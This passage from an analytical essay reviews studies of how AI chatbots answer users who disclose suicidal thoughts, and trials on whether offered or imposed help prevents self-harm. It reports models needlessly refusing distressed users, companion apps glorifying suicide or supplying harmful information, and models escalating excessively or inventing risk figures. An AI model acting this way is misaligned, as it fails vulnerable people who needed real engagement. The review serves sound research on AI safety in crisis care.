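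The chatbots almost always detected that something was wrong, but in about half the ratings they never asked directly about suicidal thoughts or safety. This omission matters for an agent that has to choose between actions because, as in the worked example earlier, the answer to one question can change which action is best. A chatbot that responds to every sign of distress with the same list of phone numbers gets no information about which users are in immediate danger.

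The clinicians' ratings were fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.77. A language model using the same rubric agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81, which suggests that developers could run the test automatically. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The model judges also missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed in the most harmful category, depending on the model used.

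The designers gave each simulated user a risk level, and the clinicians, judging only by the conversation, chose the same level 72% of the time. When they disagreed, they nearly always rated the risk lower. Their ratings of the user's openness matched the intended degree only 37% of the time. This is a problem for the benchmark because users who disclose little are the hardest to recognise, and the simulation did not reliably produce them.

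### Refusing and withdrawing

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but some also refuse when people have only said that they are suffering. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 3,247 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, nearly half from a Reddit support forum. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined outright, sent the writer elsewhere without engaging, or offered only generic text.

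Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%. The other five models, including Google's recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, rarely refused. Needless refusal therefore seems to be mainly a problem with particular models, several of them small or old.

A reply that engaged was not necessarily good, however. Goel and colleagues also checked replies for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking what the person had disclosed or affirming a harmful belief. On the Reddit posts, between 18% and 64% of each model's replies had at least one fault, most often inattention. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, did the checking, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

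Each model then answered the posts under four conditions: with labels describing the suicidal content, with a response protocol developed with clinicians, with both, and with neither. The labels made models more willing to engage but did not reliably make their replies safer. The protocol, which gave instructions for acknowledging the disclosure, checking on immediate safety and encouraging support, reduced both refusals and faults.

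Goel and colleagues looked inside some of the models for the cause. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm, and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction, **d**, along which the model's activations tend to move when it is about to refuse. The same direction helped to predict which suicidal posts a model would refuse. They then removed it from each activation **h**, using

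**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**,

where **u** is **d** scaled to length one. This reduced refusals in the two models that refused most, but in several cases it increased the share of faulty replies. The models may have been treating a cry for help as if it were a request for something dangerous. Suppressing that reaction left them with nothing better to say.

A chatbot can also pull back from a conversation without refusing to answer. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 US therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model, and annotated 829 replies. Each client revealed seven risk factors one at a time, in varying orders. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking.

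That is the opposite of what clinicians recommend, and it could make someone feel dismissed just as she becomes more open. Judd and colleagues tested only one model, which performs about as well as GPT-4o mini on academic benchmarks, so the finding may not hold for the chatbots most people use now. Still, it shows why a test that scores only the first reply can miss the problem.

### After the user says no

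The woman in the running case has already limited the help she will accept by asking the agent to tell no one. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies.

The script had three phases:

1. The user disclosed a passive wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intent to act, in words adapted from the Columbia scale.
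2. Once the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined it. She declined again after each reply that still contained a recommendation, up to ten times.
3. The user changed the subject and sent a series of messages about medieval history.

Outside help included crisis lines, professionals, friends and family. *Persistence* was the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended any of these.

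The chatbots' first replies hardly differed. They recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, and 73% also asked about the user's safety. The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 persisted through an average of 0.01 refusals, the fewest, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94, the most. Eight chatbots each stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27% of all conversations still contained a recommendation after the tenth.

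The table shows seven of the chatbots, from most to least persistent. The three middle columns give shares of replies after a refusal, and the other two give shares of conversations. "Advised distance from means" covers replies that told the user to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Advised distance from means | Recommended help again after topic change |
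|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 100% | 2% | 4% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 97% | 11% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 90% | 97% | 95% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 97% | 65% | 83% |
| ChatGPT default | 0% | 43% | 98% | 66% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 19% | 84% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 29% | 76% |

No single column measures safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply after a refusal but almost never urged her to contact anyone in those replies, although it returned to the subject in three conversations out of four. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually dropped the recommendation and did not return to it.

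Newer versions persisted less than their predecessors in all five pairs that Nepal and colleagues could compare. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines, but only slightly in Gemini Flash, which started near ten, and in the two Claude lines, which started near zero. The study cannot show why. A company might have decided that repeating a phone number annoys people, or the change might be a side effect of other training.

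The severity of the disclosure made less difference than the choice of chatbot. Chatbots kept making recommendations through 1.26 more refusals when users stated an intent to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead, after adjusting for the chatbot. Severity had a much clearer effect after the topic change, when chatbots returned to the recommendation in 68% of the conversations that began with intent and 40% of those that began with a passive wish.

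The user was refusing outside help, but only 173 of the 8,818 chatbot replies urging it (2.0%) asked what was stopping her. Suicide prevention programmes that train laypeople treat discussing a person's reasons for refusing as central to persuading them to accept help.

Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This is worrying if it encourages users to rely on the chatbot instead of people, but the measurement is weaker than the others. When other language models recoded a sample of replies, one found this behaviour in 14.5% of them, compared with 35% for the study's judge. The models also ranked the chatbots quite differently.

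### Why persistence is not benefit

Persistence measures only what the chatbot writes, but *e* depends on what the user does next. The scripted user refused whatever the chatbot wrote, and a persuasive argument for calling a friend would have scored the same as a pasted phone number. The count also stops at the first reply without a recommendation, so it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that paused for one turn to listen from one that had given up. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

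The threshold rule suggests that whether to repeat an offer of a crisis line after a user declines should depend on the risk. With the illustrative numbers, a first offer is worthwhile above a risk of 0.2%. If a user who has just said no is ten times less likely to use the line, a second offer is worthwhile only above 2%. If she also finds the repetition three times as irritating, the threshold rises to 6%. One clear offer may be enough for someone with a passing wish not to wake up, while repeating the offer is easier to defend when someone says she will act tonight.

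An agent may do more good by changing its offer of help than by repeating it. Someone who avoids helplines because she fears an involuntary psychiatric hold gains little from being given the number again. If the agent asks what is putting her off, it might learn that she would talk to a friend, or that she would call if she knew what would happen on the call. Changing the offer to fit her answer could raise *e*, whereas repeating the number mostly raises *c*.

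These conversations also differed from ordinary use. Nepal and colleagues used each model through a programming interface with no added instructions, while the apps people use may add instructions and safety layers. A real user would also explain herself, soften or change her mind.

### Companion apps

Companion apps offer users a character to befriend, and the product around the model heavily shapes how that character responds. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) therefore tested products through their public interfaces. The team, mostly at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots. A language model played six users, from teenagers to an elderly person, each at two stages, suicidal thoughts without a plan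 and explicit planning.

Another model counted harmful behaviours in each conversation, such as validating hopeless beliefs, displacing human contact or glorifying suicide. The companion apps averaged 15.1 per conversation and the general-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0. The general-purpose chatbots varied widely: Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, GPT-5.5 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 1.4. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half their conversations.

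The companion apps behaved badly both when the user was thinking about suicide and when she was planning it. Once she was planning, they more often glorified suicide, moved her closer to acting or supplied harmful information. A clinician would do much more to protect her at that point, but with these apps the conversation became more dangerous. For these products, *e* may therefore be negative even before considering whether to alert someone.

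Six experts approved most of the definitions in the scoring rubric, but they did not check whether the judging model applied them correctly. Scoring errors probably don't explain the gap between 15.1 and 1.4, but they might explain the smaller differences. The simulated users spoke and behaved like residents of Singapore, so the results might differ elsewhere.

### Weighing probability against cost

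All of these studies score what a model writes. An agent that can send messages must also judge when a decision is too uncertain to make alone. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models do this sensibly, though none of its tasks concerned self-harm. In the four main tasks, a model predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. It then either acted on its prediction or passed the decision to a human.

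Passing it on costs *c_l*, the human's time, while acting on a wrong prediction costs *c_w*. If *q* is the probability that the prediction is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c_w*. The model should therefore escalate when (1 − *q*)*c_w* > *c_l*, which means when *q* is below

1 − *c_l*/*c_w*.

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the model should act without asking only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

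To find the threshold each model actually used, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, then estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Across eight models, this threshold ranged from 53% to more than 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, by extrapolation, the model would usually escalate even if it were certain to be right.

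Those thresholds imply very different values. GPT-5-mini, with a threshold of 53%, acted as if a mistake were about twice as bad as asking a human. The smaller GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, acted as if a mistake were about eleven times as bad. Company documents don't show this difference, and model size doesn't predict it, because larger models were sometimes more cautious than smaller ones from the same family and sometimes less.

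Most models also misjudged their own accuracy, and they were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating 80% when its true accuracy was 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in some loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 in some judgements about comments. Such a bias has the same effect as a wrong threshold, because a model that overestimates its accuracy by ten points and aims to act at 75% will in practice act at 65%.

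Better instructions helped some models. When a mistake was counted as four times as bad as asking, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time by default, 76% when told this weighting, and 87% when also allowed to reason for longer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, improved from 62% to 79%, but only when it was both told the weighting and allowed to reason for longer.

Training worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the stated accuracy, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training examples. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. Its overall score fell to about 84%, and to between 48%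 and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure mattered most.

An agent facing a suicidal user is in that second situation, because nobody gives it *p*. Training it to compare *p* × *e* × *H* with *c* would make its reasoning consistent and easier to inspect, but it could also make an invented risk estimate look rigorous.

Two other differences limit how far the experiment's results apply here. Escalating always solved the problem in the experiment, which amounts to assuming that *e* is 1. Under that assumption, the agent's threshold for alerting the woman's brother would be 0.2% instead of the illustrative 1%. Escalating also returned the decision to the person who had delegated the task, who in the running case is the user herself. The equivalent here would be asking her what she wants, but messaging her brother takes the decision away from her.

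In another task, the models had to predict which group of people a driver would want a self-driving car to save, or escalate by asking a person to decide. The six models tested escalated in 68% to 98% of cases even when they had information about accuracy, and the information barely changed their behaviour. If agents treat suicide risk the same way, they might escalate whenever death comes up, however low the probability. This is a guess from a very different task, in which unnecessary escalation harmed no one.

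None of these experiments gave a model a way to contact anyone on a suicidal user's behalf. Researchers could test when an agent would do so by borrowing the design of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. They would give the agent a simulated phone, tell it the user's suicide risk and the chance that her brother could help, and find the risk at which it messaged him half the time. They could then change one fact at a time, such as whether she had named him in advance, whether she was sober when she refused, or whether he had hit her before. If this threshold stayed the same in all of these cases, the agent would not be weighing her wishes.

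## Randomised trials: what help achieves when people are free to refuse it

An agent can offer the woman in the running case a crisis line, but it can't make her call. Researchers can measure the effectiveness (*e*) of such an offer by deciding at random who gets it and following everyone. They count each person in their assigned group, even if that person refused the offer, which is called *intention-to-treat* analysis. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the offer.

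Comparing people who accept help with everyone else is misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose that, without help, 1,000 people would make 40 suicide attempts, and the 300 who would accept help would make six of those. If help halves the risk for those 300, it prevents three of the 40 attempts, so *e* is 7.5%. Multiplying the 30% acceptance rate by the 50% reduction would give 15%, twice the true figure.

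The bias can also run the other way, as it did during the largest trial described below. Simon and Shortreed (2021), in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, recall that an ethics board barred them from including patients who had actively refused help when they checked interim outcomes for safety. The comparison group had been offered no help, so nobody in it could refuse. At the last check, the help appeared to be raising the risk of self-harm. When programmers put the refusers back in, the signal fell below the level for concern. Patients who refused had the lowest risk of all, so leaving them out had made the help look more dangerous than it was.

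A trial that offers people help they can refuse can't show what happens when an agent acts against a user's wishes. It also measures what the offer adds to people's existing care, which may be extensive for hospital patients and absent for some chatbot users.

### Fifty years of trials

*Interventions for Suicide and Self-Injury* (Fox, Huang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 1,125 randomised trials from nearly 50 years, with interventions ranging from drugs and psychotherapy to postcards. The table gives the results immediately after treatment. A *risk ratio* is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so *e* is one minus the risk ratio. The 95% interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

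| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | *e* |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 9% |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.90 (0.85–0.95) | 10% |
| Suicide attempt | 0.98 (0.87–1.11) | 2% |
| Suicide death | 0.89 (0.76–1.04) | 11% |
| Self-harm, whatever the intent | 0.93 (0.84–1.04) | 7% |
| Non-suicidal self-injury | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | −11% |

Treatment reduced suicidal thoughts a little, but the trials don't show that it reduced attempts or deaths. The interval for attempts ranged from a 13% reduction to an 11% increase. Effects had not grown over the five decades, and no type of treatment was consistently better than the others. Joseph Franklin, the senior author, said in Florida State University's *FSU study finds it’s time to rethink suicide interventions* that researchers would not get far by slightly varying what they had done for decades.

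These averages may understate what help achieves for someone who would otherwise get none. About 60% of the results came from comparisons with another active treatment and only 5% from comparisons with no treatment, although Fox and colleagues found that the type of comparison made no consistent difference. The averages may also overstate what an agent's offer of help achieves, because most trials enrol people who have already agreed to take part. In the typical trial, nearly 99% of those recruited to the treatment group started treatment. Most of the results came from studies that did not report how many of the people approached had agreed to take part.

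The results for young people are worse. *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury in children and adolescents* (Harris, Huang and colleagues, 2022) pooled 112 articles and found a risk ratio of 1.06 (0.99–1.14), which gives no sign of benefit. A company can't assume that a referral that helps an adult user will also help a 15-year-old.

### Help after an emergency visit

Some trials of brief help in hospitals and emergency departments have had better results. Stephanie Doupnik and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 4,270 patients in 2020. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Brief Suicide Prevention Interventions in Acute Care Settings* sorts the help they studied into four components:

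- **Brief contact:** phone calls, postcards or letters after the visit.
- **Care coordination:** booking appointments and working with the family to make them easier to attend.
- **Safety planning:** writing a crisis plan with the patient.
- **Brief therapy:** a short course of techniques to reduce the chance of self-harm.

Patients who received such help had lower odds of a later suicide attempt (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53–0.89). An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when the outcome is fairly rare, so *e* is about 30%. The patients were also much more likely to get follow-up care, but their depression did not clearly decrease. These results make sense if the help works mainly by getting people through dangerous periods and into treatment.

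How long the benefit lasts is unclear. Le, Flego and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of brief aftercare interventions following hospital-treated self-harm*, found no evidence about the effect after the first year, so they assumed that it halved each year for five years and then vanished. They also assumed that 73.3% of patients would take up the help, but that figure was the share of patients an Australian service had found eligible, some of whom may decline.

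Safety planning is the component an agent could most easily copy. In the version developed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, a clinician and patient work through six steps:

1. List the warning signs that a crisis is starting.
2. List things the patient can do alone to cope.
3. List people and places that offer distraction.
4. List people she can ask for help.
5. List professionals and crisis services.
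6. Agree how to make her surroundings safer.

Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested this plan, together with at least two follow-up phone calls, among 1,640 suicidal patients at nine US veterans' emergency departments. Over six months, 3.03% of patients given the plan and calls had a recorded episode of suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of those given usual care (odds ratio 0.56, 95% interval 0.33–0.95). The study was not randomised. Five hospitals provided the plan and four did not, so differences between the hospitals or their patients may explain some of the gap.

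*Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) pooled six studies with 3,536 participants, not all of them from randomised trials. The risk ratio for suicidal behaviour was 0.57 (0.41–0.80), but safety planning had no significant effect on suicidal ideation. Fox and colleagues had found that treatment in general reduced suicidal thoughts, with no clear change in attempts. A safety plan may therefore help people survive suicidal thoughts without reducing them, so a chatbot company shouldn't judge its plans by whether users say they feel less suicidal.

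The 43% reduction that Nuij and colleagues found is far above the 17% that Ross and colleagues assumed for a safety plan with calls. The lower figure is the safer guide for an agent. A chatbot can take a user through all six steps in one conversation, but the patients in these studies made their plans with a clinician, and many of them had follow-up contact.

Even very light follow-up contact can help. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto began a trial in 1969 with people who had been in hospital for depression or suicidal thoughts. He and Alan Bostrom randomised 843 who had refused further care. Half received short, friendly letters that asked for nothing in return, at least four times a year for five years, and the rest heard nothing. The group that received letters had a significantly lower rate of suicide deaths for the first two years (p = 0.04), after which the difference faded.

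Later trials of letters, postcards and calls have had less clear results. Milner, Carter and colleagues pooled them in 2015 and found an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.74–1.04) for any repeat of self-harm and 0.58 (0.24–1.38) for suicide. Both estimates point towards a benefit, but both ranges include no effect. Motto's trial is still unusually relevant to the woman in the running case, because everyone in it had already refused help. If she declines an agent's offer, the agent could ask whether it may check on her in the morning, which respects her refusal and takes almost no effort from her.

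### Outreach to people flagged as at risk

The patients in those trials had already reached a hospital. A chatbot company is more likely to flag people who never asked for help, and the largest trial of offering help to such people had a troubling result. For *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomised 18,882 adult outpatients at four US health systems. On a routine depression questionnaire, all had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of recent days. In the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) expected about 4% of such patients to attempt suicide within 18 months.

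A computer assigned each patient to one of three groups:

- **Usual care.** The researchers never contacted these patients, who did not know about the trial.
- **Care management.** A care manager invited the patient to fill in regular risk questionnaires, recommended how soon she should be seen, and passed the recommendation to her own clinicians.
- **Skills training.** A coach invited the patient to an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a therapy for people who harm themselves. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, acting against an urge, and paced breathing.

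Both programmes ran for up to a year, mostly through messages on the patient's online health portal, on top of her usual care. Patients who did not answer got up to three rounds of invitations. Simon and Shortreed report how they responded:

| Response | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not make the offer, for example because of illness | 3% | 4% |
| Declined | 22% | 13% |
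| Never answered | 44% | 45% |
| Took part at some point | 31% | 39% |
| Still taking part after nine months | 17% | 2% |

Most patients therefore never used the help, even though it was free, came from their own health system and included reminders. The next table shows the results after 18 months. A *hazard ratio* compares how quickly events occur in two groups and is close to a risk ratio here. The researchers used wider 97.5% intervals because they made two comparisons with usual care.

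| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Patients who harmed themselves | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Risk over 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio, any self-harm | – | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |
| Hazard ratio, self-harm leading to hospital or death | – | 1.03 (0.71–1.51) | 1.34 (0.94–1.91) |

The paper's abstract gives 3.27% as the risk for usual care, probably by mistake, since it repeats the care management figure. The 3.1% comes from the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) and fits the hazard ratio better.

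Care management had no detectable benefit, though the interval is consistent with a reduction of up to 16%. Skills training made self-harm more common, so its *e* was about −29%. Of the 540 patients who harmed themselves, 45 died, too few to show whether either programme affected deaths.

### Why would teaching someone to breathe slowly do harm?

Skills training may not have increased self-harm. The lower end of its interval is only just above 1, so the true effect could be small, or the result could be due to chance. Patients in touch with a coach may also have been more likely to seek treatment after hurting themselves, or to tell a doctor that the injury was deliberate, which would have increased *recorded* self-harm without increasing self-harm itself.

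Simon and Shortreed had planned two checks of this explanation, but neither settled the question. They first counted only events that led to hospital or death, for which patients have less choice about seeking care. The hazard ratio stayed high, at 1.34, which counts against the explanation. They then added injuries and poisonings that were possible but unconfirmed self-harm, so that the count depended less on patients disclosing their intent. The ratio fell to 1.17 (0.97–1.41). Better disclosure may account for some of the increase, or the extra cases may simply have included accidents, which would dilute any real effect.

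The Mental Elf, a blog that summarises mental health research, reports that the three groups used other mental health services equally, which makes it less likely that the course also did harm by replacing better treatment.

A more plausible explanation is that some patients tried the course, found that it did not help and felt worse. Someone told that breathing exercises help people like her may conclude that she is beyond help if they do nothing for her. In both programmes, patients who took part but stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm. This alone is weak evidence, because people in worse trouble may be more likely to give up on anything. But many more patients stopped early in skills training (about 1,650, or 26% of the group) than in care management (about 315, or 5%). If starting and giving up is harmful, that difference would explain why only skills training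 raised the risk.

Gregory Simon himself blamed a lack of feedback. He told the NIH Collaboratory that a team sending out help this way can't know how a patient is reacting to it, and should not keep contacting someone who finds it unhelpful. The course was also a much reduced version of DBT, which normally involves months of individual and group therapy.

An earlier British trial, by Olive Bennewith and colleagues, had a similar result. General practitioners wrote to patients who had recently harmed themselves and invited them to make an appointment. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care*, a systematic review, reports that the letters hardly changed how many patients saw their doctor within six weeks (58% compared with 57%) and had no overall benefit. Patients with a history of self-harm were less likely to repeat it if their practice sent letters (odds ratio 0.57, 0.33–0.98),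 while patients without one were more likely to (1.32, 1.02–1.70). Subgroup findings are often flukes, and it is odd that a letter would have such strong effects if it did not get people to the doctor, but the result is a second reason not to assume that friendly outreach is harmless.

According to Psychiatric News (2022), Simon and colleagues concluded that these low-intensity programmes had no benefit over usual care in these health systems, especially when offered so broadly. They did not think the results were a reason not to identify people at risk. The US Suicide Prevention Resource Center adds in *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* that every patient could already see a specialist, so the programmes might do more for people who can't. Many chatbot users can't see a specialist.

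An agent that answers every mention of suicide with a breathing exercise and a link would be offering nearly the same thing as the skills training. Its advantage over Simon's coaches is that it can ask the user straight away whether the exercise helped and try something else if it didn't. Whether that removes the danger is unknown.

### Persuading people online to use a crisis line

The trial closest to an agent's situation tested whether software could get people to use the crisis services it recommended. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran it with Koko, an online peer-support service. When a machine-learning classifier flagged a user's post as signalling a crisis, the software gave the user a list of crisis services. Only 21.8% of users said they were very likely to use one. The most common reasons for not using one were that they "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were too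 intense.

Users randomly assigned to the treatment group also had a short automated exchange, in which the software asked what was putting them off and responded to the reason they gave. Several hours later, it asked everyone whether they had used a crisis service. Among those who answered, use was 23% higher in the treatment group.

This improvement is easy to make, and the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested almost never tried it. The absolute gain is still small. In the earlier illustration, where 10% of users contact a crisis line, a 23% increase would raise that share to 12.3% and *e* from 5% to about 6%.

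Even that may be an overestimate, because only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up question, and people who had used a service might have been more likely to reply. The trial relied on participants' own reports of what they did, and it did not measure whether using the service prevented any self-harm.

Evidence on language-model chatbots is weaker. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-4 chatbot that calms the user, explores what caused the crisis, makes a plan with her and asks her to promise not to hurt herself for now. In *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, they reported "high effectiveness", but nobody at risk of suicide used the chatbot in the evaluation. Twenty psychology professionals tried it and rated it on a questionnaire, with no comparison group. The statement that its suggestions "were helpful to me" averaged 6.13 out of 7. Several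 of the averages, including that one, are impossible with 20 whole-number ratings but possible with 15, so some ratings may be missing.

In 2025, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The main outcomes for its 210 adults were symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Better scores on those would not establish that a chatbot prevents suicide attempts, because symptoms and attempts may not change together. The emergency department programmes, for example, reduced attempts without clearly reducing depression.

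### How many offers prevent one attempt

A percentage reduction can sound impressive when it prevents very little. The *absolute risk reduction* is *p* × *e*, the number of percentage points by which the offer lowers the risk. Its inverse is the number of people who must receive the offer to prevent one attempt:

Number needed to offer = 1 / (*p* × *e*)

The table applies this to two of the results above, using base rates of 4% and 0.6%. Simon and colleagues expected the 4% rate over 18 months among outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts. The 0.6% is the yearly rate of attempts among all American adults.

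| Evidence | *e* | Reduction at 4% | Offers per attempt prevented | Reduction at 0.6% | Offers per attempt prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief help in acute care (Doupnik) | About 30% | 1.2 points | 83 | 0.19 points | 540 |
| Average of all trials (Fox) | 2% | 0.08 points | 1,250 | 0.012 points | 8,300 |

At a base rate of 4%, the number of offers of acute care needed to prevent one attempt has an interval of 54 to about 240. The interval for the average of all trials includes no effect, so offering help may not prevent any attempts.

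Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on how burdensome the offer is. With the illustrative values used earlier, preventing one case of serious harm justifies up to 10,000 offers of a crisis line, and every figure in the table is below that. For a programme as burdensome as alerting a contact, the limit is 500. If such a programme worked as well as the acute care programmes, the number of offers needed to prevent one case would be well under 500 at the higher base rate and slightly over 500 at the lower one.

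The first row assumes that help which works for emergency patients works equally well for people a computer has flagged. The results for Simon's patients, whose risk was close to 4%, give reason to doubt that. After skills training was offered, roughly one additional person harmed themselves for every 120 offers, whereas the first row implies one attempt prevented for every 83.

A chatbot company could test how well its offers of help work by randomising their wording, at a scale no hospital can match. It could give half the users who disclose suicidal thoughts the usual referral, and ask the other half what would make it hard to call before referring them, so no one would be denied help. If 4% of users would attempt suicide during the study after the usual referral, detecting a 30% reduction in attempts would take about 3,600 people in each group, and detecting a 10% reduction would take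 about 36,000.

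## Natural experiments: what happens when intervention is imposed

In all of those trials, people could refuse the help. If an agent sends the police to the woman in the running case after she has asked it to tell no one, she may be unable to refuse what follows, which could include several days in a psychiatric hospital. Researchers can't ethically randomise who is detained, though they have occasionally randomised what happens afterwards. Tom Burns and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 336 patients with psychosis to longer or shorter compulsory supervision as they left English hospitals, and 36% of each group were readmitted within a year. But everyone in that trial started under some legal compulsion, so it can't be used to measure the effect of detention itself.

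Comparing people whom doctors detain with people whom they release can't replace a natural experiment, because doctors try to detain those in most danger. If more of the detained patients later died by suicide, that might only mean that the doctors had correctly identified who was most at risk. Adjusting for diagnoses and past admissions helps, but medical records leave out much of what a doctor notices while examining a patient.

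### Using the choice of doctor as a coin toss

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (which includes Pittsburgh), relatives, police officers or medical staff can have someone who seems dangerous to themselves or others taken to an emergency department. A doctor must assess the person within two hours and can order up to five days in a psychiatric hospital. Holding the patient longer requires a court's permission. Patients the doctor releases almost always get a referral to voluntary outpatient care.

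Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, estimate the effect of hospitalisation using differences in how often doctors hospitalise the people they assess. Doctors near the lenient end hospitalise 64%, and those near the strict end 93%. Because doctors generally take the next patient on the list, whether some patients are hospitalised depends on which doctor is free.

Suppose two doctors each assess 1,000 similar patients, and the stricter one hospitalises 930 while the other hospitalises 640. If three more of the stricter doctor's patients die, the 290 extra hospitalisations are the likely cause, and they would have raised those patients' risk of death by about 1 percentage point on average (3/290).

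The real calculation works the same way, with 424 doctors at 14 hospitals and 16,630 adults under 65 whose first assessment was between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Emanuel and colleagues left out repeat assessments because hospitals sometimes send returning patients to a doctor who knows them. They also compared patients only with others at the same hospital, in the same month and at the same time of day.

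The estimate applies to *judgement calls*, meaning patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. These patients made up about 43% of those assessed. Nobody can identify them individually, because each patient saw only one doctor.

### Harm in the judgement calls

Among patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release, 1.1% would have died by suicide or overdose within three months if doctors had released them all. Hospitalisation raised that share by 1.0 percentage point (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 1.8), and the estimated rise in deaths grew over the following year. Hospitalisation also raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

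| Time since assessment | Rise in suicide or overdose deaths | Rise in violent crime charges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 6 months | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 12 months | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |

At three months, *e* was therefore −1.0/1.1, or about −90%. If that is right, no level of risk could justify hospitalising these patients for their own safety, even before counting the burden of detention.

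The outcome includes accidental overdoses and leaves out self-harm that people survive, so it doesn't quite match the one an agent cares about. The patients also differ from the woman in the case. About 59% of the judgement-call patients had been reported as having attempted suicide and 53% as being a danger to others, with some in both groups.

Emanuel and colleagues looked for reasons why hospitalisation might do harm. Patients' earnings fell by $1,128 in the quarter after the assessment, perhaps because people who suddenly miss a week of work lose their jobs. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month, though the evidence for this is weaker. Hospitalisation did not noticeably increase outpatient care or the use of prescribed medication. The researchers also found little evidence that patients lost their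 tolerance for drugs in hospital and then overdosed.

Lost earnings can't be the whole explanation. Emanuel and colleagues found no clear fall in earnings among patients who stayed five days or less, yet the estimated rise in deaths in that group was 1.4 points. Being detained may do harm that no county database records, such as damaging a patient's trust in her family or doctors.

### How much weight the result can bear

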